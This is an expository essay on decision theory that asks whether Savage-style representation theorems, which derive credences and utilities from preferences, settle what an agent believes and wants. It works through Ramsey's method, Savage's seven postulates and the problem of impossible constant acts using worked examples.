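# Whether choice-based representation theorems fix what agents want

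## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they should choose, when they are unsure of the outcome. Its central results include representation theorems, which connect an agent's preferences with numbers for how strongly it believes and wants things. The best known is by the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, they match those of someone who maximises expected utility with essentially one set of beliefs and desires. Many economists and philosophers have inferred that an agent's choices settle what it believes and wants. Others think the theorems don't prove enough to support that inference.

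### One choice, two explanations

Ada takes an umbrella to work. She may think rain is likely and mildly dislike getting wet, or think rain is unlikely but hate getting wet. Either account explains her choice, because choices come from beliefs and desires together. McGinn uses the umbrella in *Belief, Desire, and Action* to argue that neither the desire to stay dry nor the belief that umbrellas keep people dry is enough on its own to make someone take one.

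Decision theorists set out such a problem as a table. The rows are the acts open to the agent. The columns are states, the facts the agent is uncertain about and its choice does not affect. Each cell holds the outcome of that row's act in that column's state, described in every respect the agent cares about.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, carrying it | dry, carrying it |
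| Leave it at home | wet | dry, hands free |

The numbers in the table are credences and utilities, which Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces in much this way. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually modelled as a probability between 0 (certain that it is false) and 1 (certain that it is true). A utility is a number for how strongly an agent wants an outcome. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so we have to choose them, as with temperature scales. For Ada, let staying dry with her hands free have utility 0, and let the nuisance of carrying an umbrella be one unit. Staying dry while carrying it then has utility −1.

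The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in the state that would produce it:

EU(act) = Cr(state 1) × U(outcome 1) + Cr(state 2) × U(outcome 2) + …

Suppose Ada's credence in rain is 0.8 and getting wet has utility −5 for her. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4. Taking it has utility −1 whatever the weather, so an expected utility maximiser takes it. Now suppose her credence in rain is only 0.1, but getting wet has utility −40.

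| Account of Ada | Credence in rain | Utility of getting wet | EU of taking it | EU of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks rain likely, mildly dislikes getting wet | 0.8 | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| Thinks rain unlikely, hates getting wet | 0.1 | −40 | −1 | −4 |

The two accounts agree on Ada's choice and on both expected utilities. Making the umbrella heavier would not distinguish them, because on either account Ada would carry it until the nuisance exceeded four units. That threshold is her credence in rain multiplied by her dislike of getting wet, which is 4 on both accounts.

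A different kind of choice does separate them. Suppose Ada must choose between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry. She will bet on rain if her credence in rain is 0.8 and against it if her credence is 0.1, provided that the prize is worth as much to her in either weather and that winning it is all that matters to her in the bet. Finer comparisons could in principle determine her exact credence, and dividing 4 by that credence would then show how much she minds getting wet. Schwarz (2012), in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, describes the general method, which is to find two outcomes, one of which the agent prefers, and then see which proposition it would rather have the better outcome depend on.

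So one choice leaves Ada's mind open, but a large enough body of choices might not. The theorems give that thought a precise form.

### What a representation theorem is

A preference is a ranking of one thing above another. Theorists disagree about whether it is a mental state or a pattern of choice. Thoma reports in *Decision Theory* that some take a preference to be a judgement that one thing is more worth choosing, while others take it to be a disposition to choose that thing. A choice disposition is what an agent would choose in a given situation, whether or not the situation ever arises. For example, Ada is disposed to bet either on rain or against it, even if nobody ever offers her the bet.

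A representation theorem is a proof that preferences meeting stated conditions can be reproduced by a numerical rule. The conditions go by the name of axioms. One that all the standard theorems share is transitivity: if an agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z. Where the rule is expected utility, the theorem guarantees a credence function and a utility function such that, for any X and Y in the range of the agent's preferences,

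the agent ranks X at least as high as Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

Most such theorems add a uniqueness clause, which states how many credence and utility functions fit the preferences. In Savage's theorem, only one credence function fits, and the utility function is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. That choice doesn't affect how options are ranked or the relative sizes of the differences in utility. If we double each of Ada's utilities on the rain-likely account and add 10, getting wet goes from −5 to 0, carrying the umbrella from −1 to 8, and being dry with free hands from 0 to 10. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 8 and leaving it has 2, so taking it still ranks higher. Getting wet is still five times as far below the best outcome as carrying the umbrella is.

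The uniqueness clause appears to contradict a claim philosophers often make. As Schwarz puts it, they hold that an interpreter can always offset odd beliefs with odd desires and still make sense of all the same choices, actual and hypothetical. The umbrella example makes this seem plausible. But on a common reading of the theorems, such offsetting should be impossible once the agent's preferences are rich enough.

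### Why some hoped to ground the mind in behaviour

Beliefs and desires are about things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the examples of Galileo's belief that the earth moves and Pia's hope that it will rain. The intentional content of such a state is what it is about ("intentional" here doesn't mean "on purpose"). It is hard to explain how a physical thing comes to have states with content. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks what about a swarm of particles could settle that it believes in extraterrestrial life, if people are nothing but large swarms of particles.

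Behaviour looks like a promising place to search, since it can be described in physical terms. But as Ada's umbrella illustrates, we can infer desires from choices only if we already know the beliefs, and vice versa. In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed measuring belief by assuming that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. *Belief and decision* (Appiah 2011) takes this passage as a starting point. Savage's theorem derives credences and utilities together from preferences alone, so it seems to remove the need to know either beliefs or desires in advance. The earlier theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern takes the probabilities as given and derives only the utilities.

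Philosophers call the wider project radical interpretation, Donald Davidson's term for working out an agent's beliefs and desires from facts stated without any mental vocabulary. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, explains the task through an ordinary man called Karl. The interpreter may know everything about Karl's physical make-up, surroundings and ancestry, and what he would have done had his life gone differently, but may not start from any fact about what Karl or anyone else thinks or feels. David Lewis developed an influential theory of how the task might go, in which choices alone are not enough. On a more direct approach, which uses a representation theorem, if Karl's choice dispositions satisfy the theorem's axioms, his credences and desires simply are the ones under which those choices maximise expected utility.

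The ambitious form of the hope is to define credences and utilities entirely in non-mental, non-normative terms. In *Representation Theorems and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Elliott (2015) concluded that no theorem then available could support such a definition, but defended the more modest claim that such theorems can help explain what it is to have credences and utilities. Even this claim leaves a question about the preferences that go into the theorem and where an interpreter would get them.

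### From choosing to preferring

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) wrote that to say a person prefers act f to act g means, "loosely speaking", that the person would decide on f if required to decide between the two with no other act available. He saw that this explanation does not cover indifference, because someone who does not care which act to perform still has to perform one, and the choice then reveals no preference. He suggested adding a tiny bonus to one of the acts, since an indifferent person should then choose whichever act carries it. But the tester would need to know beforehand what counts as a bonus for that person, so the test, as he admitted, partly begs the question. He liked asking people to introspect even less, because he thought it important that decisions should settle preference, at least in principle.

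According to the revealed-preference principle, which generalizes this idea, an agent prefers X to Y exactly when it would choose X if X and Y were its only options. Elliott states a version for option sets of any size, on which the agent would choose whichever member of the set it most desires. Both versions are about hypothetical choices. Ada could also have called a taxi or stayed at home, but the principle concerns what she would do if her only options were to take the umbrella or leave it. Thoma reports that many economists use a stricter version, on which a person prefers X to Y only if she actually chose X when Y was available. That version could never yield the preferences a representation theorem needs, because nobody faces more than a small fraction of the choices involved.

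Economists have also based a theory of value on choice. Schwarz's *Objects of revealed preference* describes their common assumption that utilities reduce to choice dispositions. If an agent's dispositions satisfy the right constraints, some utility function represents them, and economists take that function to be the agent's true one.

Savage distinguished two ways of reading his postulates, as a rough prediction of how people behave and as a standard of consistency for making decisions. Only the second mattered directly to his book. Later writers put his theorem to broader use. Using it to find out what people want requires that people's preferences actually satisfy the postulates, at least approximately.

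### The three steps

The argument from what Ada would choose to what she wants has three steps.

1. **From choices to preferences.** Ada would take the umbrella if she had to take it or leave it, so she prefers taking it. The revealed-preference principle licenses this step.
2. **From preferences to numerical functions.** Her preferences among umbrellas, bets and a great many other things satisfy the axioms. One credence function therefore fits them, and one utility function up to zero and unit. Say that they give rain 0.8 and getting wet −5.
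3. **From functions to real beliefs and desires.** Since the credence function gives rain 0.8, Ada really is fairly confident that it will rain, and since getting wet comes out at −5, she really does mind it only mildly.

Savage's mathematics applies only to the second step, and it doesn't establish whether Ada satisfies the axioms. The other two steps need separate arguments. Thoma lists assumptions that correspond closely to the steps: the agent's choices must reflect its preferences most of the time, its preferences must mostly obey the axioms, and the probabilities and utilities the theorem supplies must correspond to its actual beliefs and desires. The last assumption is easy to overlook because the functions are called "credence" and "utility" from the start. Elliott (2017) points out in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that there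 is a gap between the claim that someone can be represented in a certain way and the claim that she really is that way.

The first and third steps also trade off against each other. If we define preferences as dispositions to choose, the first step is almost trivial, but the theorem then starts from only a pattern of choice, and the third step has to get from that pattern to a state of mind. Treating preferences as judgements shortens the third step, but a person can then choose against her preferences, so her choices are less certain evidence of them.

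Some decision theorists, whom Thoma calls constructivists, decline to take the third step. They treat credences and utilities as only a convenient way to summarise preferences, and Thoma reads Savage's presentation of his theory this way. The position is consistent, but a summary of Ada's preferences cannot also explain them or show whether she is worried about the weather or about her clothes.

### Evidence and constitution

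"Do Ada's choices settle what she wants?" can be a question about evidence or about constitution. The question about evidence is whether an observer could find out what she wants from what she would choose. The question about constitution is whether her choices make it the case that she wants something, so that nothing more is involved in her wanting it. Her choices might be a reliable sign of desires that consist in something else, such as the internal states that cause the choices, just as smoke is excellent evidence of fire but does not make anything a fire. Or her dispositions to choose might constitute her desires even though no observer could ever learn most of those dispositions, since most of the choices in question will never come up.

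An objection to one claim may not be an objection to the other. An observer may not know what options Ada thought she had, or whether she preferred the umbrella or was indifferent when she picked it up. Elliott classes difficulties like these as problems with the method of inferring preferences from choices. They give no reason to think that the revealed-preference principle is false. Elliott does think it is false, but argues for that separately.

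Failures of uniqueness also matter differently on the two views. Beliefs and desires are underdetermined when several different sets of them fit all the admitted facts. For an observer who only wants evidence about Ada, this is a practical problem. If her choices could be explained either by her thinking rain likely or by her hating rain, the observer can ask whether she saw the forecast. A theorist who holds that choices constitute desires cannot settle the matter this way, because on that view there is nothing further for her answer to be evidence of. If both explanations fit every choice she would make, the theorist must either admit other kinds of fact or accept that it is indeterminate how much Ada minds getting wet.

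## What Savage's theorem proves

Whether two accounts of Ada could fit every choice she would make depends largely on the second step, from preferences to numerical functions. Frank Ramsey worked out a way to take this step in an essay he wrote in 1926, published in 1931, the year after he died. Few people discussed the essay until Savage's book came out in 1954. Ramsey's method is easier to follow, but Savage's theorem avoids some of its weak points.

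### Ramsey's method

The traditional way to measure a belief is to offer bets on it and find the lowest odds the person will accept. Ramsey thought this method was fundamentally sound but, as Gaifman and Liu (2017) explain in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, he saw two problems with it. The more money people have, the less they value an extra pound, so their willingness to bet can depend on the size of the stakes as well as the odds. Some people also like or dislike betting for its own sake. Ramsey therefore replaced the money with whole ways the world might go, and offered gambles such as "world A if p is true, world B if it is false".

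He measured utilities first. For this he needed a proposition whose truth makes no difference to the person in itself, which he called ethically neutral. Suppose that Ada doesn't care in itself whether a certain coin lands heads. She prefers world A to world B, but is indifferent between "A if heads, B if tails" and "B if heads, A if tails". If she maximises expected utility and her credence in heads is c, then

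c × U(A) + (1 − c) × U(B) = c × U(B) + (1 − c) × U(A),

which simplifies to (2c − 1) × (U(A) − U(B)) = 0. The two worlds differ in utility, so c must be 1/2.

We can now use the coin to compare differences in utility. Suppose Ada is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails". Since heads and tails have the same weight, U(A) + U(D) = U(B) + U(C), and so U(A) − U(B) = U(C) − U(D). If B and C are the same world, that world is halfway between A and D in utility. We can give the best world utility 100 and the worst 0, find a world halfway between them and give it 50, then find one halfway between that and the best and give it 75, and so on.

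With utilities in hand, Ramsey could measure any credence. Suppose Ada is indifferent between getting world M for certain and a gamble that gives her A if it rains and D if it doesn't. Then

Cr(rain) = (U(M) − U(D)) / (U(A) − U(D)).

If A has utility 100, D has 0 and M has 80, her credence in rain is 0.8. Because these worlds are complete in every respect she cares about, it must rain in A and not in D.

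Ramsey's method has several weak points. He imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty", at least in the subject's eyes, who can deliver whole worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* reports the objection that anyone who came to believe this would change many of her other beliefs, including some of those being measured. Ramsey also assumed that people maximise expected utility, at least approximately. Some of his eight axioms are hard to defend as conditions of consistency. One requires that an ethically neutral proposition exists, but someone can care a little about everything without being inconsistent. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* later developed a theorem that doesn't need this assumption. Ramsey's definition of credence also requires an assumption beyond the eight axioms, that the formula gives the same answer whichever suitable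 worlds we put into it. Gaifman and Liu show by simple algebra that this amounts to assuming that the worlds already lie on an expected-utility scale.

Savage reversed the order. He obtained credences first, from a ranking of acts alone, and then used them to measure utilities.

### States, events and act functions

Savage's theory starts with a set of states and a set of outcomes. An event is a set of states. If someone is unsure which of a dozen eggs are rotten, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states, and the event that exactly one egg is rotten contains 12 of them. States have to be detailed enough to determine each act's outcome. In another of Savage's examples, a man wonders whether to break a doubtful sixth egg into a bowl that holds five good ones. If he also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, he needs four states instead of two.

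An act function assigns an outcome to every state, and Savage treats two acts with the same outcomes in every state as the same act. Each row of Ada's umbrella table is an act function. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, assigns "wet" to rain and "dry, hands free" to no rain. Three outcomes and two states give 3 × 3 = 9 act functions, and the theory requires Ada to rank all nine. Some of these match nothing she could do, such as one that leaves her wet only if there is no rain.

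Act functions can also represent plans. Breaking the egg into the bowl "and in case of disaster have toast" is one act function, and breaking it into the bowl and going to a restaurant in case of disaster is another. In principle, a person could choose a policy for her whole life in one decision. Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to demand this in practice, and thought people have to apply the theory to small, artificially isolated problems. He had no general rule for isolating them.

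### The seven postulates

Some notation makes the postulates shorter. "f ≽ g" means that Ada ranks f at least as high as g, "f ≻ g" that she prefers f to g, and "f ∼ g" that she is indifferent between them. If E is an event, fEh is the act function that agrees with f in every state in E and with h in every other state. A letter for an outcome, such as x, also stands for the constant act that has that outcome in every state. So xEy is a bet that yields x if E occurs and y if it doesn't. An event is null if Ada never cares what an act function assigns to the states in it. These turn out to be the events with probability 0.

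| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ada can compare any two act functions, and her ranking is transitive. | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h |
| P2 | If two act functions agree outside an event, it doesn't matter to their ranking what they agree on. | fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEk ≽ gEk |
| P3 | Ada ranks outcomes the same way given any event that isn't null. | If E is not null, xEh ≽ yEh if and only if x ≽ y |
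| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes. | If x ≻ y and v ≻ w, then xAy ≽ xBy if and only if vAw ≽ vBw |
| P5 | She prefers some outcome to some other. | x ≻ y for some x and y |
| P6 | If she prefers f to g, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that putting any outcome there, in either f or g, would leave her preference intact. | If f ≻ g, then for any x there are events E₁, …, Eₙ that divide up the states, with xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg for every i |
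| P7 | If, given E, she ranks f at least as high as every outcome g has in E, she ranks f at least as high as g given E. The same holds with "at least as low". | If f ≽ g(s) given E for every s in E, then f ≽ g given E; likewise with ≼ |

P2 formalizes what Savage called the sure-thing principle. He introduced it with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the outcome of the next presidential election affects how attractive it is. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win.

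Put this way, the principle is about what someone would prefer if he knew something, and the formal theory has no term for knowledge. Savage got round this by comparing act functions that differ only within an event. Suppose a friend offers Ada two of these four tickets:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | concert | coffee |
| Ticket 2 | film | coffee |
| Ticket 3 | concert | cake |
| Ticket 4 | film | cake |

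If Ada prefers ticket 1 to ticket 2, P2 requires her to prefer ticket 3 to ticket 4. The first two tickets differ only in what she gets if it rains, so her preference must depend on that difference. Replacing the coffee with cake on both tickets doesn't change what she gets if it rains. We can then define "Ada prefers the concert to the film given rain" without mentioning what she knows.

The informal principle follows from P1 and P2. Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of someone who prefers reading to jogging if it's cloudy, and also if it isn't. One plan is to read if it's cloudy and jog if it isn't. This person prefers that plan to jogging regardless of the weather, and prefers reading regardless of the weather to that plan. By transitivity, they prefer reading to jogging.

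Some preferences only appear to violate P3. A shopper who can afford only one of two things before a picnic prefers a bathing suit to a tennis racket, but would switch if she learned that the picnic would not be near water. Savage replies that the outcomes, rather than being ownership of a suit or racket, are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the others swim. Learning where the picnic is doesn't change how she ranks those outcomes.

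P4 requires that the size of a prize not affect which event someone would rather bet on. If she would rather have a dollar prize depend on one event than on another, Savage thought it would be unreasonable for her to switch when the prize drops to a penny. He conceded that a penny might not be worth the trouble of thinking, and dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

To motivate P6, Savage imagined tossing a coin many times. Suppose Ada prefers f to g, and we change f so that it has a terrible outcome if the tosses come out in one particular sequence. With enough tosses, that sequence is so unlikely that she should still prefer the changed f to g. P6 therefore excludes people for whom some outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

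### From bets to a ranking of events

Savage starts the proof by defining what it means for Ada to think one event more likely than another. In his example, a man has just taken a brown egg and a white egg from his icebox. A tester asks him to pick one and guess that it is good, and promises him a dollar if he is right. Whatever happens, the tester will exchange both eggs for good ones, so the man has nothing else at stake. If he bets on the brown egg, Savage counts him as thinking it more likely to be good than the white one.

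In symbols, if x ≻ y, then Ada thinks A at least as likely as B just when xAy ≽ xBy. P5 guarantees that there are two prizes to use, and P4 that any other pair would give the same answer. Mayo-Wilson proves in detail that, given P1 to P5, this ranking of events has three properties:

- Ada can compare any two events, and the ranking is transitive.
- If neither A nor B overlaps with D, then A is at least as likely as B just when "A or D" is at least as likely as "B or D".
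- No event is less likely than an impossible one, and an event that is certain is more likely than an impossible one.

The second property comes from P2. Adding D to both events means Ada also wins the prize on either bet if D obtains. The bets still differ only in states where exactly one of A and B obtains, so adding D can't affect which bet she prefers.

A ranking like this needn't determine any numbers. If the only states are rain and no rain, and Ada thinks rain more likely, her credence in rain could be anything above 1/2. A ranking with all three properties may even fit no probability function. Gaifman and Liu cite a 1959 result by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, who found such a ranking of the events formed from just five states.

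### From the ranking to a unique probability

P6 solves both problems by supplying events fine enough to measure other events with. Suppose the forecast is less certain one morning, and Ada is about to toss a coin three times. There are eight possible sequences of heads and tails, and she is indifferent about which one to bet on. She would rather bet on rain than on any five of the sequences together, but would rather bet on any six together than on rain.

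Any probability function that fits these preferences has to give each sequence 1/8, so it has to give rain a probability between 5/8 (0.625) and 6/8 (0.75). With ten tosses there are 1,024 sequences. If her preferences place rain between 716 and 717 of them, its probability is between about 0.6992 and 0.7002. Each further toss halves the interval, and at most one number can lie in all the intervals, so if her credence is 0.7, no other value will fit.

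The same test separates the two accounts of Ada's umbrella. If her credence in rain is 0.8, she ranks a bet on rain between a bet on six sequences and a bet on seven. If it is 0.1, she would rather bet on a single sequence than on rain.

The proof can't assume that such a coin exists. The mathematicians Bruno de Finetti and B. O. Koopman had each assumed that the states can be divided into any number of equally likely events. Savage preferred P6 because it doesn't require Ada to think every sequence of tosses equally likely. From P6 he proves that, for any number n, the states can be divided into n nearly equally likely events, meaning that any r + 1 of them together are at least as likely as any r. If k is the largest number of these events that together are no more likely than rain, the probability of rain must lie between (k − 1)/n and (k + 2)/n. As n grows, these limits converge on a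 single number.

The hard part is showing that such divisions exist. Savage does this by repeatedly splitting events in half. To split an event, he first divides it into two large pieces and a leftover, chosen so that neither large piece is more likely than the other piece and the leftover together. He then repeatedly moves part of the leftover into the large pieces, and each time the part he moves is at least as likely as what remains. The leftover eventually becomes less likely than any given event that isn't null, and in the limit the two pieces are equally likely.

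That last move requires combinations of infinitely many events to count as events. Savage admitted that this "may seem peculiar" in a theory that doesn't require probabilities to add up over infinitely many events, but he saw no way to avoid it. Gaifman and Liu avoid it by repeatedly splitting events into three, which forms a tree, and handling many small leftovers at once. The ranking still determines a unique probability function. There may be no event with a probability of exactly 1/2, but there are always events with probabilities as close to 1/2 as we like.

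### From probabilities to utilities

Once we know Ada's credences, we can use them to measure her utilities. Give her best prize a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. Suppose she is indifferent between a holiday for sure and a bet that pays the best prize on six of the eight coin sequences and nothing on the other two. The bet has an expected utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, so the holiday has a utility of 0.75.

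Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used the same idea for lotteries with known probabilities. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a computer-checked proof of their theorem for a finite set of outcomes. The theorem assumes that Ada's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive, and that it satisfies continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if she prefers lottery p to q and q to r, she prefers some mixture of p and r to q, and q to some other mixture of p and r. Independence requires that if she prefers p to q, she also prefers a mixture of p and r to a mixture of q and r in the same proportions. Like Savage's theorem, this one fixes utilities up to a choice of zero and unit.

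In Savage's theory, P2 plays much of the role of the independence axiom. It lets us replace what an act function gives in one event with something the agent values equally, without changing how much she values the whole. Suppose Ada's credence in rain is 0.7, and an act function gives her the holiday if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. She values the holiday the same as a 3/4 chance of the best prize. We can therefore replace the holiday with the best prize in a part of the rain event that has three quarters of its probability, and with nothing in the rest, and she will be indifferent to the change. She now has a simple bet on the best prize, which she wins with probability 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525. This is also the expected utility of the original act function if the best prize has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0.

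Every act function with finitely many outcomes, all of which lie between the best prize and nothing, reduces to a bet on the best prize in this way. Since Ada ranks such bets by how likely she is to win, she ranks these act functions by expected utility. The result also constrains choices that we didn't use to measure anything. She must rank the "holiday if it rains" act function above a bet on four coin sequences (0.5) and below a bet on five (0.625), or she breaks one of the postulates.

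Savage needs P7 only for act functions with infinitely many outcomes. He considered the suggestion that these never matter in practice, since even a human lifespan, rounded to the nearest microsecond, has only finitely many possible lengths. He resisted this suggestion because the same argument would rule out infinite sets in all of applied mathematics, where they make many problems much simpler. Gaifman and Liu reply that the purpose of Savage's theory is philosophical, and that act functions with finitely many outcomes are enough for that purpose.

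### The exact uniqueness clause

Suppose Ada's ranking of all the act functions satisfies P1 to P7. Then there is a probability function P on events and a bounded utility function u on outcomes such that, for all act functions f and g,

f ≽ g if and only if EU(f) ≥ EU(g).

We calculate EU as before, using the credences from P and the utilities from u. If there are infinitely many outcomes, an integral replaces the sum. According to the uniqueness clause, if a probability function P′ and a utility function u′ also fit Ada's ranking in this way, then P′ = P and u′ = a × u + b, for some positive number a and some number b. These two numbers reflect the choice of unit and zero.

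Elliott stresses that uniqueness results like Savage's are always relative to a decision rule and to assumptions about the functions that go into it. Savage's rule is expected utility, and a different rule might fit the same ranking with different credences. Savage also assumes that utility depends only on the outcome. If it could vary with the state, many other pairs of functions would fit. The theorem also doesn't show that P has to be a probability function, because it establishes uniqueness only among probability functions. Elliott points out that functions that break the laws of probability might also fit, although they would have to rank events in the same order as P.

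P assigns probabilities only to events, which are sets of states. Ada's own acts are not part of the states, so the theorem gives her a credence that it will rain but none that she will take her umbrella.

### Rationality and richness

Some of Savage's postulates are plausible as conditions that a rational person's preferences should meet, while others mainly ensure there are enough act functions to measure with.

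Transitivity, P2, P3 and P4 have the best claim to be conditions of rationality. Savage defended transitivity by appealing to his own experience. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the same discomfort as when someone showed him that his beliefs contradicted one another, and he found it easy to give up one of the three preferences. The other half of P1, that Ada can compare any two act functions, is harder to defend in this way. Savage admitted that it was tempting to allow for pairs she can't compare, since people seem to waver without being indifferent. He guessed that such a theory would lose much of its power and gain little realism, but he hadn't tried to develop one. P7 extends to infinite cases the plausible principle that an act function f is at least as good as another, g, if f is at least as good as everything g could lead to.

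P5 only excludes people who don't care what happens to them. P6 is much more restrictive, and it is not a condition of rationality in the same sense. It can't hold if there are only finitely many states, because then some event that isn't null is too small to divide. Someone who thinks only about whether it will rain violates P6 without making a mistake. P6 also settles a question on which reasonable people differ. Suppose a marksman fires at a wall. Koopman held that an exact point on the bullet hitting an exact line on the wall must be more likely than something impossible, even though both have probability 0. If Ada agreed and preferred a bet on the exact hit to a bet on something impossible, she would violate P6. Savage thought the choice between Koopman's view and the one P6 requires was a matter of mathematical taste.

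Savage also relied on assumptions that he didn't list as postulates. The ranking has to cover every way of combining parts of different acts, and for every outcome there has to be a constant act, which yields that outcome in every state, even when that is hard to imagine.

Uniqueness depends on these assumptions about richness. Gaifman and Liu observe that in the omelet problem, where the egg is either good or rotten, the man's preferences constrain his credences and utilities but don't determine them. They say this is generally true when there are finitely many events. Ada could therefore satisfy every condition of rationality on the list and still have preferences that fit many different credences in rain. For her preferences to fit only one, she must also rank bets on coin sequences of every length, though nobody will ever offer her most of those bets.

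## What Savage's act functions stand for

Ada has to rank even stranger things than the bets on coin sequences, because Savage's ranking covers every way of assigning outcomes to states. To work out that ranking from her choices, we have to say what an act function stands for. It could be something Ada can do now, something she could do in other circumstances, or a gamble she can only imagine.

### Acts the agent can perform now

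Savage needs a constant act for every outcome. If all of these acts were open to Ada, she could choose to be dry with her hands free whatever the weather. Elliott points out that any minimally rational agent in this position would pick the constant act with the best outcome. Her choice would then show which outcome she likes best, but not how likely she thinks rain is. The theorem would apply only to gods who can bring about any outcome at will, and Elliott thinks Savage clearly didn't intend that.

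The revealed-preference principle is about hypothetical choices, so an act function could also stand for something Ada can't do today. If her bicycle is at the repair shop, she can still prefer cycling to walking, and she would cycle if she had it back.

### Acts she could perform in other circumstances

Savage's omelet problem shows how far this second reading can take us. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, call the cook John and assume that he can't keep the sixth egg for later. He has three options:

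| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

With six outcomes and two states, there are 6 × 6 = 36 act functions. John can perform three of them. Another six combine one outcome from each column in a new way. For example, one gives him a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with nothing to wash either way. He could do this if he could recognise a rotten egg without breaking it, so it makes sense to ask whether he would choose it if he had the chance.

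The other 27 act functions put at least one outcome in a column where it doesn't appear in the table. Some are only unusual. For example, John could drop the bowl and lose all five eggs even though the sixth is good. But nothing he could do would turn five good eggs and a rotten one into a good six-egg omelet, which the constant act for that outcome requires. No outcome appears in both columns, so all six constant acts are among the 27.

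Some combinations of state and outcome are close to contradictory. Gaifman and Liu describe a traveller who plans to fly to a nearby city and finds at the airport that her flight has been cancelled. If the flight had left as usual, she would have arrived by plane at a certain time. Savage's theory needs an act that has this outcome, or at least one of the same value, in the state where there is no flight.

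The decision theorist Peter Fishburn had raised this difficulty in 1970. He observed that the outcomes possible in one state may differ from those possible in another, and that the two sets might not overlap at all. He knew of no axiom system that avoided assuming that every outcome is possible in every state, and he left the question open.

John can receive the same sum of money whether the egg is good or rotten, so if some sum is worth as much to him as a six-egg omelet, we could put that sum in the table instead. Gaifman and Liu doubt that this equivalence means much for someone in the middle of making an omelet. We could let John throw out all the eggs and choose between gambles for money, but they call this device artificial. It would also give up what they see as the main attraction of Savage's system, its ability to evaluate outcomes other than gains and losses of money or goods.

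### How much an outcome includes

Whether the theory needs impossible acts depends on how finely we divide outcomes. Suppose Ada cares about every detail of the world, so that no two possible worlds have the same utility for her. In one world, she walks to work without her umbrella and stays dry. An act could guarantee her something exactly as good only if she performed it in that world and no other. But she also walks to work without her umbrella in a world that differs only in the number of leaves on a tree. Elliott argues that there is almost certainly at least one world in which everything she does is something she also does in some other world. If so, no possible act guarantees an outcome with that world's utility.

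Now imagine that Ada cares only about whether she gets wet. There are two outcomes, and if the states are rain and no rain, there are four act functions. She can perform all of them:

- Jumping into a swimming pool gets her wet whatever the weather.
- Staying indoors keeps her dry whatever the weather.
- Walking without an umbrella gets her wet only if it rains.
- Sitting in a greenhouse whose sprinklers run only on dry days gets her wet only if it doesn't rain.

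Elliott concludes that Savage's assumption becomes more plausible as outcomes become coarser. Savage's axioms don't require fine outcomes, so the assumption may be true of some agents. But it is problematic for most people, because they care about many things.

Describing the outcomes coarsely doesn't avoid the problem when the agent cares about finer differences. Under a coarse description, the shopper with the bathing suit and the tennis racket seemed to violate P3, until Savage added detail to the outcomes. As Gaifman and Liu observe, the added detail doesn't make constant acts any easier to find. The shopper would now need an act that gives her the enjoyment of a swim with her friends even when she is sitting on a shadeless beach with her new racket, which is less credible than the constant acts that the coarse description required.

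Schwarz raises a more general problem. If an outcome is a complete way for the world to be, it includes the history that led to it. Suppose Ada can either have a concert ticket for certain or accept a bet that gives her the ticket if it rains. Savage treats both options as having the same outcome if it rains. But only one of the resulting worlds contains a bet that Ada won, so they are different worlds. Two alternative acts can never share an outcome in this sense, but Savage's method of measuring credences relies on bets that share their prizes.

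Schwarz notes that the two worlds can still have the same utility, so we could follow Elliott and treat an outcome as a set of equally desirable worlds. The certain ticket and the winning bet then lead to the same outcome, provided that Ada doesn't care how she got the ticket. Schwarz asks what would follow if we required in general that the utility of a state of affairs not depend on the choices in its history. Anyone who enjoys winning bets, or regrets having taken them, would violate this requirement. An interpreter who imposes it on Ada also assumes something about what she wants before the theorem has supplied any utilities.

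### Gambles that exist only in the imagination

Savage could reply that Ada and John only have to consider the strange act functions, not perform them. People often think about things that can't happen, and decision theorists often use hypothetical cases. Gaifman and Liu don't object to ordinary hypothetical cases, and they accept that John can probably imagine a miracle that produces a six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. But the theory also requires him to take the miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside things that could really happen, and eventually to give it a utility. They think this is too much to ask even of an idealized agent.

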